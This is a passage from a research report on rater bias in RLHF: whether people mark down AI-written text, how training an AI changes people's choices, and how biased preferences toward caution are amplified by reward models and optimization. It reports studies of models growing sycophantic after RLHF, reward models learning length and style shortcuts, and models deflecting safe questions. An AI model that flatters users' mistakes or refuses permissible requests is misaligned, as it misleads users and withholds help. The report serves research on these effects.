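That idea did not hold up in a much larger project, *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj and colleagues, 2026, *Journal of Experimental Psychology: General*). In its 16 experiments, 27,491 participants typically read and rated one piece of writing. Some read that an AI had written it, and others that a human had, usually "a participant in a prior study". According to *The authenticity penalty*, a summary for publishers, the AI label lowered ratings by 6.2 percent on average (d = 0.24), and the effect was significant in 14 of the 16 experiments.

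Raj and colleagues tried many ways to remove the penalty. They varied the point of view, the emotional tone and whether the characters were people, animals, aliens or robots, but found no consistent pattern. In one experiment, participants first read an article about how capable AI is, and the penalty stayed the same. Giving the AI a name and a personality made the penalty larger in one experiment but not in two repeats. Describing the work as a human-AI collaboration did not earn better ratings than crediting the AI alone. Even prize-winning stories by human writers were rated about 0.39 points lower when participants read that an AI had written them.

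Another experiment, with 3,590 participants, is more relevant to raters. The researchers asked half the participants to judge a story's artistry and the other half to judge its objective quality and coherence. The penalty for the machine label was about the same in both groups, so telling raters to be objective may do little to reduce it. The lipogram result suggests that a rule they can check would work better, although there is much less evidence for this.

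The researchers think people mark down AI writing because it seems inauthentic. Across the experiments that measured authenticity, the AI label lowered ratings by 0.33 points. After the researchers accounted for how authentic participants found the text, the remaining effect was 0.03 points and no longer significant. But the same participants rated both the writing and its authenticity, so someone who disliked a story might have called it inauthentic for that reason. If authenticity really is the cause, the penalty should be smaller for wiring instructions, because readers don't look for sincerity in them.

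Not every experiment on fiction finds a penalty. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) showed each of 254 Americans one of two very short stories by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, labelled as written by a human, labelled as written by an AI, or unlabelled. The average rating, on a 1 to 7 scale, was 4.72 with the human label and 4.52 with the AI label. They found that the label had no reliable effect on ratings of creativity, enjoyment, originality or willingness to recommend the story. Unlabelled stories got the lowest average, 4.37, which is hard to explain if the AI label puts people off.

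The difference between the two labels is d = 0.14, with a margin of error from about −0.17 to 0.45. This result is compatible both with no penalty and with the 0.24 that Raj and colleagues found in their larger project. With about 80 people per label, an experiment would detect a true effect of 0.24 only about a third of the time.

The label did change how long people thought the story had taken to write. They guessed about 148 minutes for the human and about 6 for the AI, and those who guessed a longer time also tended to enjoy the story more. People with a low opinion of AI were less willing to recommend the story when it had an AI label, while people with a high opinion of AI showed no such difference. Raters who like AI could therefore produce different training data from raters who don't, even if the average penalty in the general public is close to zero.

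An AI label may lower people's ratings of a text without changing their behavior. Martin Abel of Bowdoin College gave 654 people the start of a short story, labeled as written by either a human or an AI. Those who saw the AI label rated it lower, but they spent just as long reading it and were willing to pay or work just as much to finish it. This is more reassuring for publishers worried about sales than for AI developers, because RLHF trains models on people's stated judgments.

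### Which results apply to a chatbot's raters?

The experiments differ in what people read and in how they judged it.

| Experiment | Text | Task | Effect of the AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haverals and Martin | Literary passages | Choose between two | 13.7-point gap in choices |
| Zhu and colleagues | Rephrased text, summaries, persuasion | Compare labeled texts | Preference score of over 30% for the human label |
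| Raj and colleagues | Stories and poems | Usually rate one text | 6.2% lower (d = 0.24) |
| Festor and colleagues | Relationship advice | Rate five texts | 0.12 to 0.22 points lower out of 5, not significant at p < 0.01 |
| Wang and colleagues | News article | Rate its accuracy | 0.16 points lower out of 5 |
| Todasco and Cesare | Very short stories | Rate one text | 0.20 points lower out of 7, not significant |

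Apart from Zhu and colleagues' result, the effects are closer in size than the researchers' conclusions suggest. With d = 0.24, someone who saw the human label would give a higher rating than someone who saw the AI label about 57 percent of the time. In Haverals and Martin's experiment, people chose the passage with the human label at the same rate. The drop in ratings for GPT-4's relationship advice is about d = 0.23, although Festor and colleagues count it as evidence that the bias is limited.

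The experiments most like a rater's task put two texts side by side, one labeled as human and the other as AI. In RLHF, a chatbot's raters compare two machine answers, so an equal deduction from both cancels out. Seeing a human alternative also seems to make people harsher toward AI. In the consumer data, the average response to AI was −0.38 when the same people judged both an AI and a human, and −0.19 when different people judged each. The results from Zhu and colleagues and from Haverals and Martin may therefore exaggerate how much raters mark down answers because a machine wrote them.

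The advice, summaries and news articles are closest in subject matter to what chatbots usually write. Stories and poems are a poorer guide to how raters judge chatbot text, except when the raters are judging creative writing. People seem to mark stories and poems down for lacking authenticity or effort. This has little to do with blame, since a rater could object to a machine's poem for those reasons without worrying that anyone would get hurt.

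None of these experiments varied how dangerous the text was. To find out whether raters penalize risky answers more when they come from a machine, researchers would need to show people both the wiring instructions and the advice to call an electrician, each under a human's name and under an AI's, and check whether the AI label lowered ratings of the instructions more than ratings of the advice.

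## Do people give different feedback when they know it trains a machine?

In a bargaining game about dividing money, players who believed that their choices would train an AI turned down unfair offers more often than other players did, even though this meant giving up some of their own pay. The experiments didn't involve chatbot answers or questions about blame, so applying the results to raters takes some inference.

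In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers of less than about 30 percent of the total.

In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) had 213 people each respond to 24 offers of between $1 and $6 out of $10. Half the offers came from another participant and half from an AI. The researchers told 110 of the players that their choices would train an AI that they would meet in a later session, and reminded them in every round with a webcam icon and the words "Offer used to train AI". The other 103 were not told about any training. A second experiment, with 335 people, added a group who were told that other participants would face the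 trained AI but they would not.

The paper charts the acceptance rates without giving percentages, but its test statistics imply these effect sizes (Cohen's d). A higher number means that people training an AI accepted fewer offers than people who weren't.

| Group | Unfair offers ($1 to $3) | Fair offers ($4 to $6) |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, training an AI they would face | 0.36 | No significant difference |
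| Experiment 2, training an AI they would face | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Experiment 2, training an AI others would face | 0.69 | 0.29 |

In the second experiment, most of the extra rejections of "fair" offers were of $4 offers, so people who were training an AI seem to have raised the lowest offer they considered decent.

In the paper's statistical model for the second experiment, the odds that someone training an AI would accept an offer of average size were about a fifth of the odds for someone who wasn't. For example, a person who would normally accept such an offer 80 percent of the time (odds of 4 to 1) would accept it about 44 percent of the time when training an AI (odds of 0.8 to 1). The average acceptance rate for a whole group would fall by less, because some people accept or reject nearly everything.

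Players lost little money by rejecting unfair offers to train the AI. They received 5 percent of what they had earned in one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer could cost them at most 15 cents. If every amount came up equally often, someone who rejected all the unfair offers earned an average of 5 cents less than someone who accepted them all. Other studies have found that people accept more unfair offers when more money is at stake, so the effect might shrink if training an AI cost more. But a rater usually loses nothing by choosing one answer over another, so the small stakes make the game more like a rater's job.

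### Five experiments and a lasting change

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reported five experiments with this game, and people changed their behavior whether or not they could benefit directly from the training. According to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, a news release from the researchers' university, WashU, each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 people, and fairness cost players "a few bucks". That is far more than the 2023 players stood to lose.

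People still gave up money to make the AI fairer when the researchers removed the webcam icon, according to GovTech's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us*. One worry had been that the icon made people feel watched and that they were only trying to look fair.

The change also outlasted the training. Participants played again two or three days later, after the researchers told them their choices would no longer train an AI. Those who had trained one in the first session, which took only about five minutes, kept playing as they had before. Treiman and colleagues describe this as a habit. Participants may also have wanted to be consistent with their earlier choices, or the first session may have changed their view of what a fair offer is.

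If raters form habits this easily, telling them that a new batch of judgments is only for evaluation won't be enough to remove the effect. OpenAI's InstructGPT labelers made this kind of switch, first producing training data and then judging the finished models under different priorities.

### Does it matter who will face the AI?

In the 2023 study, people who were training an AI for others rejected unfair offers about as often as people who expected to face it themselves (p = 0.69). Treiman and colleagues take this as evidence that people wanted to help others as well as themselves. However, TRIADS, the university research program that funded the work, describes a further version in which nobody in the study would face the trained AI. The results were much the same, which a wish to help future players can't easily explain.

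*Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2022) reports a German experiment that seems at first to contradict these results. In it, 161 people, mostly students, chose 30 times between two ways of splitting money with a partner who had no say. An algorithm learned from each person's choices and then made a 31st choice for them, which also counted toward the pair's pay. Some deciders knew their choices would also train the algorithm for a future pair. They were no more generous than those whose choices affected only their own pair.

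Linking the deciders' extra payment to what their counterparts in the future pair received didn't make them more generous either. They chose fairer splits when there was a 50 percent chance that the payment would depend on the other person's share instead. The change was larger than their financial interest could explain. Klockmann and colleagues suggest that not knowing whose share would determine their payment helped people look beyond their immediate interests.

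The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Everyone in the German experiment knew they were training an algorithm, so it could only compare different beneficiaries of the training. Treiman and colleagues also found no difference when they changed only the beneficiary. Both teams' results fit the idea that people respond to the fact that they are training an algorithm and think less about who will live with the outcome. But the German groups had only 30 to 34 deciders each, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

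### Instinct or strategy?

In the early experiments, the AI was learning to make offers. A selfish player who expected to face it later had a good reason to reject low offers, because the AI might then learn to make higher ones. *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) removed this reason by having the AI learn to respond to offers instead. In a follow-up session, either the players or other participants would propose splits to it. A player who wanted the most money should now accept every low offer, because accepting earns a little immediately and trains the AI to accept low offers later.

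Participants rejected unfair offers anyway. The researchers conclude that people rely more on intuition than on deliberation when they train an AI. The result is good evidence that people weren't maximizing their pay, but weaker evidence that they weren't deliberating, since someone could decide after careful thought that they want a machine that refuses unfair deals.

Kool raised a similar doubt about the 2024 experiments, which didn't ask people about their motives. He suggested that the task may have brought out people's natural tendency to reject unfair offers, and that they may not have been thinking about future consequences.

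The newest study in the series suggests that AI training changes people's behavior only if they take in some information about it. In *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026), participants chose whether to let their data train an AI and whether to read about how the data would be used. Most agreed, and most didn't read the information. Those who agreed without reading played much like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read it rejected more unfair offers. In a second experiment, a detailed explanation had about the same effect as a brief one.

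People chose whether to read the information, so those who read it may already have been more conscientious or more concerned about fairness. If the information itself caused the difference, it should affect paid raters more than ordinary users, because raters have to read instructions before they start. A user who clicks thumbs-down under a chatbot's answer may have agreed to AI training months earlier without reading about it.

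### Reporting, teaching and punishing

A player who rejects $2 out of $10 could be doing at least three things, and the computer records the same rejection for each. They may be reporting a preference, because they would rather have nothing than accept such a split. They may be teaching the proposer to offer more next time. Or they may be punishing the proposer, who they think deserves to lose the other $8.

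A rater's choice between two answers can be just as ambiguous. Standard RLHF treats the choice as a report of the rater's preference, which can cause errors if the rater meant to teach the model something.

Suppose 73 of 100 raters really prefer the light-switch instructions to the advice to call an electrician. As before, the reward model should score the instructions one point higher. But suppose 30 of those 73 also think the model is a bit too casual about danger in general, so they choose the cautious answer to nudge it. The instructions then get 43 votes and the advice to call an electrician gets 57. The Bradley-Terry formula gives a score difference of ln(0.43 / 0.57), or about −0.28, so the reward model ranks the cautious answer higher. These 30 raters wanted the model to take a little more care when it explains wiring, but the reward model has learned that it is better not to explain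 wiring at all.

Ho, Cushman and colleagues titled a 2019 paper *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication not reinforcements* (cited in *Curriculum Design for Teaching via Demonstrations*, 2021). A teacher who is communicating also expects to adjust the message as the pupil improves. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020), 104 pairs of people played a game in which one taught the other through written messages. Teachers began by correcting specific behavior and moved toward general evaluations as the learners' scores rose.

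Stored preference data can't adjust in this way. If the model becomes more careful halfway through training, the 30 nudges are still in the dataset, and the reward model keeps scoring the wiring instructions lower. Collecting new comparisons on the improved model would give raters a chance to stop correcting it.

This doesn't mean developers should treat every choice as a lesson. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) compared two kinds of robot that inferred people's goals from demonstrations. One took the demonstrations at face value, and the other assumed the person was trying to teach. The literal robot did at least as well even when people were teaching. Wrongly assuming that people were teaching also did more harm than wrongly taking them literally. But taking people literally is safer with demonstrations, because a person who demonstrates a task in order to teach it is still showing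 the robot what they want, whereas the 30 raters chose the answer they liked less.

### Are people blaming the machine?

The experiments varied whether people were training an AI, but none measured how much people blamed it. The nearest thing to blame in these experiments is punishment. One prominent theory holds that people reject unfair offers because the offers make them angry and they want to punish the proposer.

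In the 2023 study, players rejected unfair offers from the AI about as often as those from humans, and neither experiment found a significant difference. If people were especially keen to punish machines, they should have rejected the AI's offers more often. The researchers point out that players saw only an anonymous outline of a human, which may have made them less angry at human proposers than they would have been face to face.

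Earlier studies mostly found that people accept unfair offers more often from a machine than from a human, though one found the reverse. In *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024), the lowest offer people would accept averaged 4.17 from an AI and 4.12 from a human. That gap is about d = 0.03, far smaller than any of the training effects in the table above.

Teaching probably explains the extra rejections better than blame toward the machine does, although the version in which nobody would meet the AI suggests that some of this teaching had no practical purpose. But Treiman and colleagues never told players how the AI would learn, and they suspect that players would punish it more if they thought it was trying to maximize its own earnings.

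The researchers regard the change in behavior as a problem for AI systems that are supposed to learn people's unbiased preferences. But a person's ordinary behavior isn't always the better guide to what they want from a machine. Someone might accept $2 because a little money is better than none, and still think nobody should make such an offer. If they reject low offers when training an AI, their rejections may be closer to the rule they endorse. Similarly, a rater who would follow a neighbor's wiring instructions may sincerely think a chatbot should be more careful with strangers.

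Whether a developer should want the endorsed rule depends on what the AI is for. In the article, which GovTech republished from the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch*, Treiman gives the example of people who drive extra carefully because their driving is training a self-driving car. The car would learn to drive perfectly, which could be dangerous in St. Louis, where drivers often run short yellow lights and may not expect the car in front to stop. A self-driving car has to fit in with how people really drive, but developers usually have no reason to make a chatbot copy how people behave without thinking.

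People also differ in what they endorse. In 2016, Twitter users deliberately taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to write racist and anti-Semitic posts, and the company shut it down within 16 hours. A system that learns from feedback can't distinguish good lessons from bad ones using the feedback alone.

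## Which biases survive when a rater compares two machine answers?

A bias survives the comparison only if it affects the two answers unequally. A rater who marks down everything a machine writes by the same amount will still choose the same answer. But if the rater marks down a machine's risky answers more than its safe ones, the choice may change, and the reward model can learn from it.

The derivation below is original to this report. It combines the Bradley-Terry model with an assumed rule for how a rater scores an answer, and it uses invented numbers.

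### What cancels and what doesn't

Suppose a rater judges an answer by its quality and makes two deductions. A constant penalty, c, comes off everything a machine writes and nothing a human writes. A content-dependent penalty grows with some feature of the answer, in this case the risk of harm. The rater multiplies the risk by a weight, w, which may be larger for machines than for humans:

score = quality − c − w × risk.

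When a machine wrote both answers, the difference that goes into the Bradley-Terry formula is

d = (quality of A − c − w × risk of A) − (quality of B − c − w × risk of B),

which simplifies to

d = (quality of A − quality of B) − w × (risk of A − risk of B).

The constant penalty has dropped out. The weight on risk remains, unless the two answers are equally risky.

In the light-switch example, let answer A be the instructions, with a quality of 1.0 and a risk of 0.5. Answer B is the advice to call an electrician, with a quality of 0.5 and no risk. The weight for humans is 0.5.

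| How the rater judges | Score of A | Score of B | Difference | Share choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As if a human wrote both (c = 0, w = 0.5) | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 56% |
| With a constant penalty (c = 1, w = 0.5) | −0.25 | −0.50 | 0.25 | 56% |
| With a larger weight on risk (c = 0, w = 1.5) | 0.25 | 0.50 | −0.25 | 44% |
| With both (c = 1, w = 1.5) | −0.75 | −0.50 | −0.25 | 44% |

The constant penalty makes the rater think much less of both answers but doesn't change how often the rater chooses the instructions. The fall from 56 to 44 percent comes entirely from the weight. Once the weight passes 1, the instructions' extra half-point of quality no longer makes up for their risk, so the majority flips. If raters were more lenient toward machines and ignored risk (w = 0), 62 percent would choose the instructions.

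The constant cancels within each rater's comparison, so it doesn't matter if some raters dislike machines more than others do. It can also vary from one prompt to the next. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, point out that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt leaves the probability of every choice unchanged. So a rater can mark machines down more on electrical questions than on cooking questions and still make the same choices, as long as both answers to each question lose the same amount.

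Kobalczyk and van der Schaar add that such shared factors rarely have a simple additive effect. For example, readers value brevity more in a summary than in a story. Their point is about features of the prompt, but it also applies to authorship when both answers share it. Knowing that a machine is speaking may change what the rater wants from an answer. A rater who thinks machines shouldn't give electrical advice will mark down the wiring instructions but not the advice to call an electrician, so the rater's view of what machines should do survives the comparison.

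The formulas of Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo give a rough idea of how much bias might survive. For a severely harmful accident, about three-quarters of the machine's disadvantage comes from the harm, and that part wouldn't cancel. But the formulas predict judgments of wrongness, and nobody has shown that raters' choices follow them. The source-label effects measured on texts don't show how much would survive either, because they combine the penalty that would cancel with the one that wouldn't.

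### How a constant penalty can still leave a trace

A constant penalty can affect which comparisons enter the dataset. In instructions reproduced in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic told crowdworkers to choose a button near the middle if both replies were about equally good or bad, especially if both had serious problems. A crowdworker who thought poorly of everything the machine wrote could have pressed the middle buttons more often, and the researchers, who dropped the weakest preferences, would then have removed those comparisons.

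In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a public dataset, three to five annotators judged each pair of answers and could mark both as invalid. If a dislike of machines made them do so more often on some topics, the reward model would be trained on fewer examples from those topics. It would be less accurate there, but not necessarily more cautious.

The penalty also has to be the same for both answers to cancel out. A rater may know that a machine wrote both and still react more strongly to the one that sounds like a machine. The deduction then depends on style and survives the comparison, as a deduction for risk does.

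### When one answer comes from a human

Suppose raters see two identical copies of the wiring instructions, one labeled as human-written and the other as machine-written. With the numbers above, the human copy scores 0.75 and the machine copy scores −0.75. The difference is 1.5, so 82 percent of raters choose the human copy. The constant penalty accounts for 1 point of that difference, and the extra weight on risk accounts for the other 0.5. If both copies instead advised calling an electrician, 73 percent of raters would choose the human copy, because that answer carries no risk and only the constant penalty applies.

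A reward model usually receives the text without the label, so it must give identical copies the same score. It therefore can't reproduce the 82 to 18 split, and the bias would look like noise.

In a real dataset, however, human and machine answers differ in wording. Suppose every machine answer is a bulleted list, every human answer is in paragraphs, and the answers are otherwise equally good and carry no risk. The reward model can then reproduce the raters' choices by taking a point off for bullets. If it does, it will later score a machine answer in paragraphs one point above an equally good machine answer in bullets, although the raters never objected to lists. The constant penalty on machine answers no longer cancels because the reward model has learned it as a penalty on style.

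Reward models pick up shortcuts of this kind. ByteDance's *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) warns against making training pairs by deliberately adding errors to good answers, because the reward model tends to learn the patterns that distinguish edited text from the original. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI had labelers make small improvements to summaries. Its larger reward model preferred the improved version 83 percent of the time, close to the 84 percent for a separate group of people. But the model had also learned a bias toward length. When the improvement made the summary shorter, the model preferred it only 63 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for people.

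An ordinary accuracy test may not reveal the shortcut. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) explains that a reward model can score almost perfectly on held-out data by relying on an irrelevant feature, if that feature also accompanies the real cause there. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured a milder version of this by training reward models on answers whose truthfulness and instruction-following were correlated to different degrees, then testing them on answers where the correlation was reversed. Accuracy was 64.5 percent for the model trained without correlation and 57.8 percent for the one trained with a correlation of 0.9. On new answers that resembled each model's own training data, their accuracy differed by only 1.7 points.

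### Do real datasets mix human and machine text?

In most well-documented cases of training on human feedback, raters compare machine answers with each other. OpenAI's labelers ranked only model outputs for InstructGPT's reward model. *WebGPT* (2021) describes an OpenAI system that answered questions by searching the web, and its reward model learned from about 16,000 comparisons between model-written answers. If raters penalized every machine answer by the same amount, the penalty would cancel out in all of these comparisons.

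Some datasets include human-edited text. Late in Anthropic's project, some crowdworkers could rewrite one of the model's replies. The researchers then recorded the rewrite as better than the original, in place of the crowdworker's choice between the two model replies. This affected less than 10 percent of a batch of 22,000 comparisons, out of about 162,000 in total. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a similar option for Meta's vision data, where annotators could correct mistakes in the answer they had chosen. Edits like these associate human wording with the better answer even if nobody is biased against machines. Most edits are presumably improvements, so the reward model should score them higher, but it may also learn to reward the editors' incidental habits.

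Newer collections often add comparisons that no rater judged, so these pairs can't reflect a rater's bias in choosing between the answers. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), from Nvidia, describes a reward model trained on 82,000 pairs, including 10,000 from HelpSteer2 and 40,000 from HelpSteer3. The developers generated more pairs by having a stronger model write the bad answers and a weaker model write the good ones. They considered this reversal crucial because the good and bad answers would otherwise have been too easy to tell apart.

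Developers more often compare human and machine text when they evaluate a finished model. People preferred WebGPT's answers to those of its human demonstrators 56 percent of the time, and to the top-voted answers on Reddit 69 percent of the time. For the Reddit comparison, the researchers removed citations from the model's answers to make the source less obvious, but noted that the difference in style still left the comparison "less blinded". If raters had known the source and applied a constant penalty of 1, a model that won 56 percent of the time would have won about 78 percent without the penalty. Such a penalty could make a model look much closer to human performance than it is. The penalty would affect training only if the developer reused the comparisons, as OpenAI did with many of the model-against-model comparisons it had collected to evaluate WebGPT.

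### Instructions that set a different standard for machines

Any extra weight on risk in the data may come from the developer's instructions. Anthropic's guidelines said that on important or sensitive questions the AI should be "even more humble" and encourage the user to seek expert advice. A crowdworker who followed them would have good reason to choose the answer that advised calling an electrician, whatever they thought of machines.

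The same guidelines discuss a reply about introducing a dog to a cat, in which the assistant mentions its own pets and a son named Cody. The instructions call this misleading and dishonest because an AI has neither, though a human who had both could honestly write the same words. The content-dependent penalty for machines is clearly correct here, and a model would be worse if it didn't learn from it.

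OpenAI's advice to imagine a customer assistant could have had the opposite effect if it led some labelers to apply the weight they would use for a human.

### Single ratings and thumbs

Some developers ask people to rate one answer at a time, as Google did for LaMDA, an early chatbot. OpenAI's labelers rated each output from 1 to 7 and then ranked the outputs, but only the rankings trained the reward model. A constant penalty for machine answers could have lowered all the ratings without changing the rankings.

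A reward model trained to predict the ratings themselves also learns their overall level. This makes no difference when the model chooses among answers to the same prompt, since they all lose the same amount, but it can matter when a developer compares scores across prompts. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) study a developer who scores a large pool of answers to many prompts and keeps only the best, for example as training data for another model. If raters take a point off machine answers about wiring and nothing off those about cooking, the wiring answers rank the same relative to each other, but the developer keeps fewer of them. The next model then sees fewer examples of how to answer questions about wiring.

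Developers still have a good reason to use the overall level of ratings. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained some reward models to match the average rating of each prompt's answers and others to match only the differences between those answers. When the larger of two model sizes was used to select the top 30 percent of answers, those chosen by the models trained to match averages were rated 0.12 points higher on a scale from 0 to 4. The models trained only on differences were slightly better at ranking answers to the same prompt (76.1 versus 75.3 percent accuracy). However, the averages would include any penalty specific to a topic along with useful information about quality.

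A constant penalty on machine text may also fail to cancel if different people rate the two answers. If one annotator takes a point off machine text and another doesn't, the answer the stricter annotator rates will look a point worse. If annotators are assigned to answers at random, this adds noise but doesn't favor risky or cautious answers.

Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are cruder still. Suppose the chance of a thumbs-up follows the same curve as the Bradley-Terry formula and is 50 percent when an answer's score is zero. With the weight used for humans and no constant penalty, the wiring instructions get a thumbs-up 68 percent of the time and the advice to call an electrician 62 percent. A constant penalty of 1 cuts these figures to 44 and 38 percent. The instructions still get more thumbs-ups, but a developer who keeps only answers that most users like would now discard both.

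Users also choose whether to vote. If a dislike of machines makes people more likely to press thumbs-down but no more likely to vote when they are satisfied, the votes will exaggerate that dislike. Users can also vote after trying the advice. Someone who got a shock from following it could return to press thumbs-down, which is much closer to a blame judgment than anything a paid rater does.

The ratings people give to answers may not predict which answer they choose in a direct comparison, even when authorship plays no part. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 graduate students judge 720 pairs of replies from Anthropic's dataset. Each student rated both replies in a pair and also chose between them. The choice implied by their ratings matched their direct choice only 60 percent of the time. Most of the mismatches involved a tie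 in one format, but in about 12 percent of cases the student reversed their preference. Lower ratings for machine text in an experiment are therefore weak evidence of which of two machine answers the same people would choose.

### Why ordinary preference data can't show the bias

Suppose a developer finds that 44 percent of raters chose the wiring instructions. At least three explanations fit.

| Explanation | Quality of A and B | Weight on risk for machines | Weight on risk for humans |
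|---|---|---|---|
| Raters are stricter with machines | 1.0 and 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Raters are strict with everyone | 1.0 and 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Raters don't find the instructions more useful | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Each gives a difference of −0.25 and the same 44 percent, but only the first involves a bias related to authorship. A million more comparisons of the same kind would measure the 44 percent more precisely, but wouldn't show what raters would have chosen if they had thought a human wrote the answers. The constant penalty is even harder to find because it doesn't affect the choices. As *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) explains, comparisons determine the scores only up to an added constant. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to choose a zero point, and they set it at the average score of answers their labelers had written.

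To estimate the effect of something, the data must include cases both with and without it, a condition statisticians call positivity. If every rater knows that a machine wrote every answer, the data include no cases without that knowledge, and the condition fails. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested a comparable situation using partly synthetic labels. Raters focused on helpfulness saw only ordinary requests, while raters focused on harmlessness saw only attempts to provoke harmful replies. When the reward models had to predict each group's choices on the other kind of prompt, they were right just under 55 percent of the time, barely better than guessing.

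Adding some human-written answers doesn't fully solve the problem, because human and machine answers would still differ in style and quality. Comparing cautious raters with less cautious ones doesn't fully solve it either, especially when raters write their own prompts, as Anthropic's did. People who distrust machines may ask them different questions, so a difference between the two groups' choices could come from the questions.

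Researchers can find a content-dependent bias in machine-only data when they have a separate standard to check against. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) used hidden instructions to make models sound more or less assertive, and compared crowdworkers' judgments of factual errors with their own careful checks. Crowdworkers missed more errors in assertive answers. When models answered cautiously, the researchers found fewer factual errors than usual, but the crowdworkers thought there were more. This bias survives a comparison between two machine answers because one can be more assertive than the other. The researchers could detect it by checking the facts, but no comparable standard exists for how much raters should care about risk.

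Their results also count against the idea that raters always reward caution. The least assertive answers got the lowest quality ratings, and of the ten kinds of error they examined, refusing a reasonable request lowered an answer's overall score the most. Raters might see the advice to call an electrician as a refusal and choose the wiring instructions. But the tasks were summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and fewer than 1 percent of the answers were harmful, so the study can't show how much weight raters give to risk.

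## How much can biased labels change the trained model?

In theory, biased labels can change the trained model a lot. In the light-switch example, holding machines to a stricter standard changed the choices of only 12 in every 100 raters. The calculation below shows how training on those choices could raise the model's share of cautious answers from 14 to 54 percent. Experiments confirm that wrong labels change reward models and the answers they select, but none has tested labels biased by blame toward machines.

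### How training amplifies a difference

Shapira and colleagues worked out how training changes any trait of a model's answers. They assume ideal training, which finds the best possible balance between scoring highly and staying close to the starting model. Such training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(k × score), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The optimization pressure k equals 1/β, where β is the one in the penalty that Ouyang and colleagues used.

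Suppose the model gives only two kinds of answer to the light-switch question, cautious answers and instructions, and all answers of the same kind get the same score. The formula then becomes

new odds of caution = old odds of caution × e^(k × gap),

where the gap is the cautious answer's score minus the instructions' score. If 30 percent of the starting model's answers are cautious, the old odds are 0.3 / 0.7, or 0.43. With the invented numbers used earlier, the cautious answer scores 0.25 points lower when raters apply their standard for humans, and 0.25 points higher when they apply a stricter standard for machines. With a pressure of 4, training multiplies the odds by e^(−1), or 0.37, in the first case and by e^1, or 2.72, in the second.

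| Optimization pressure | Share of cautious answers if caution scores 0.25 lower | Share if caution scores 0.25 higher |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 25% | 35% |
| 4 | 14% | 54% |
| 10 | 3% | 84% |

Training can therefore make a model far more one-sided than its raters. If the model had started with an even split, a pressure of 1 would have reproduced the raters' split of 56 to 44, while a pressure of 4 would have widened it to 73 to 27. The pressure of 4 is only an illustration, and its effect depends on the scale of the scores, since doubling every score has the same effect as doubling the pressure.

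In reality, answers of the same kind get different scores. The general formula allows for this:

change in the share of cautious answers = p × (1 − p) × (C − I) / Z.

Here p is the starting share of cautious answers. C is the average of e^(k × score) among the cautious answers, I is the same average among the instructions, and Z is the average among all answers. In the example, with the instructions' score set to zero, C is 2.72, I is 1 and Z is 1.52. The change is 0.3 × 0.7 × 1.72 / 1.52, or 0.24, so the share rises from 30 to 54 percent, as before.

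The p × (1 − p) term means that training changes a trait most when about half of the starting model's answers show it. If only 1 percent of the starting answers had been cautious, the same gap and pressure would have raised the share to just under 3 percent. A bias toward caution should therefore matter most for questions that the starting model sometimes answers and sometimes deflects.

Under light training pressure, only the average scores of the two kinds of answer determine which way the model moves. Under heavy pressure, a few answers with very high scores can outweigh the rest. For example, if most instructions scored slightly below the cautious answer but a few scored far above it, light pressure could make the model more cautious and heavy pressure could make it less cautious.

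### Which comparisons matter

A gap between cautious answers and instructions can come only from comparisons that pair one with the other. When both answers give instructions, the raters' choice doesn't show whether they would have preferred advice to call an electrician. If raters saw two random answers from a model that is cautious 30 percent of the time, 42 percent of the pairs would be mixed (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). For a model that is cautious 1 percent of the time, only about 2 percent would be.

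For these mixed pairs, Shapira and colleagues measure the raters' bias by the average log-odds of their choices, not by how often each kind of answer wins. The two measures can conflict. Suppose raters compare a cautious answer with ten sets of instructions. They choose the cautious answer 60 percent of the time against nine of them, but only 1 percent of the time against the tenth, which is excellent. The cautious answer wins 54 percent of all the comparisons, but its average log-odds are (9 × 0.41 − 4.60) / 10, or about −0.09, so the reward model scores it slightly lower than the instructions on average. Light training would therefore make the model less cautious, while a developer who counted only wins would expect it to become more cautious.

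The researchers tested the later part of this process, from reward to behavior. For each question containing a user's mistake, they had a model write 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. In some prompts the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, and in others the user challenged the model's first answer and asked if it was sure. The reward models favored agreement slightly more often when the user challenged the answer.

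The selection results described earlier fit the theory, since agreement rose only where agreeing answers scored higher on average. A model also agreed with users' mistakes more often after RLHF than before it.

The experiments didn't measure the biases of the people whose choices trained those reward models. The claim that raters' biases carry over into the reward depends on the mathematical proof, which assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can fit any pattern. The experiments also tested agreement with users, not blame, so we can't infer from them how often reward models favor caution.

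### Random errors and one-way bias

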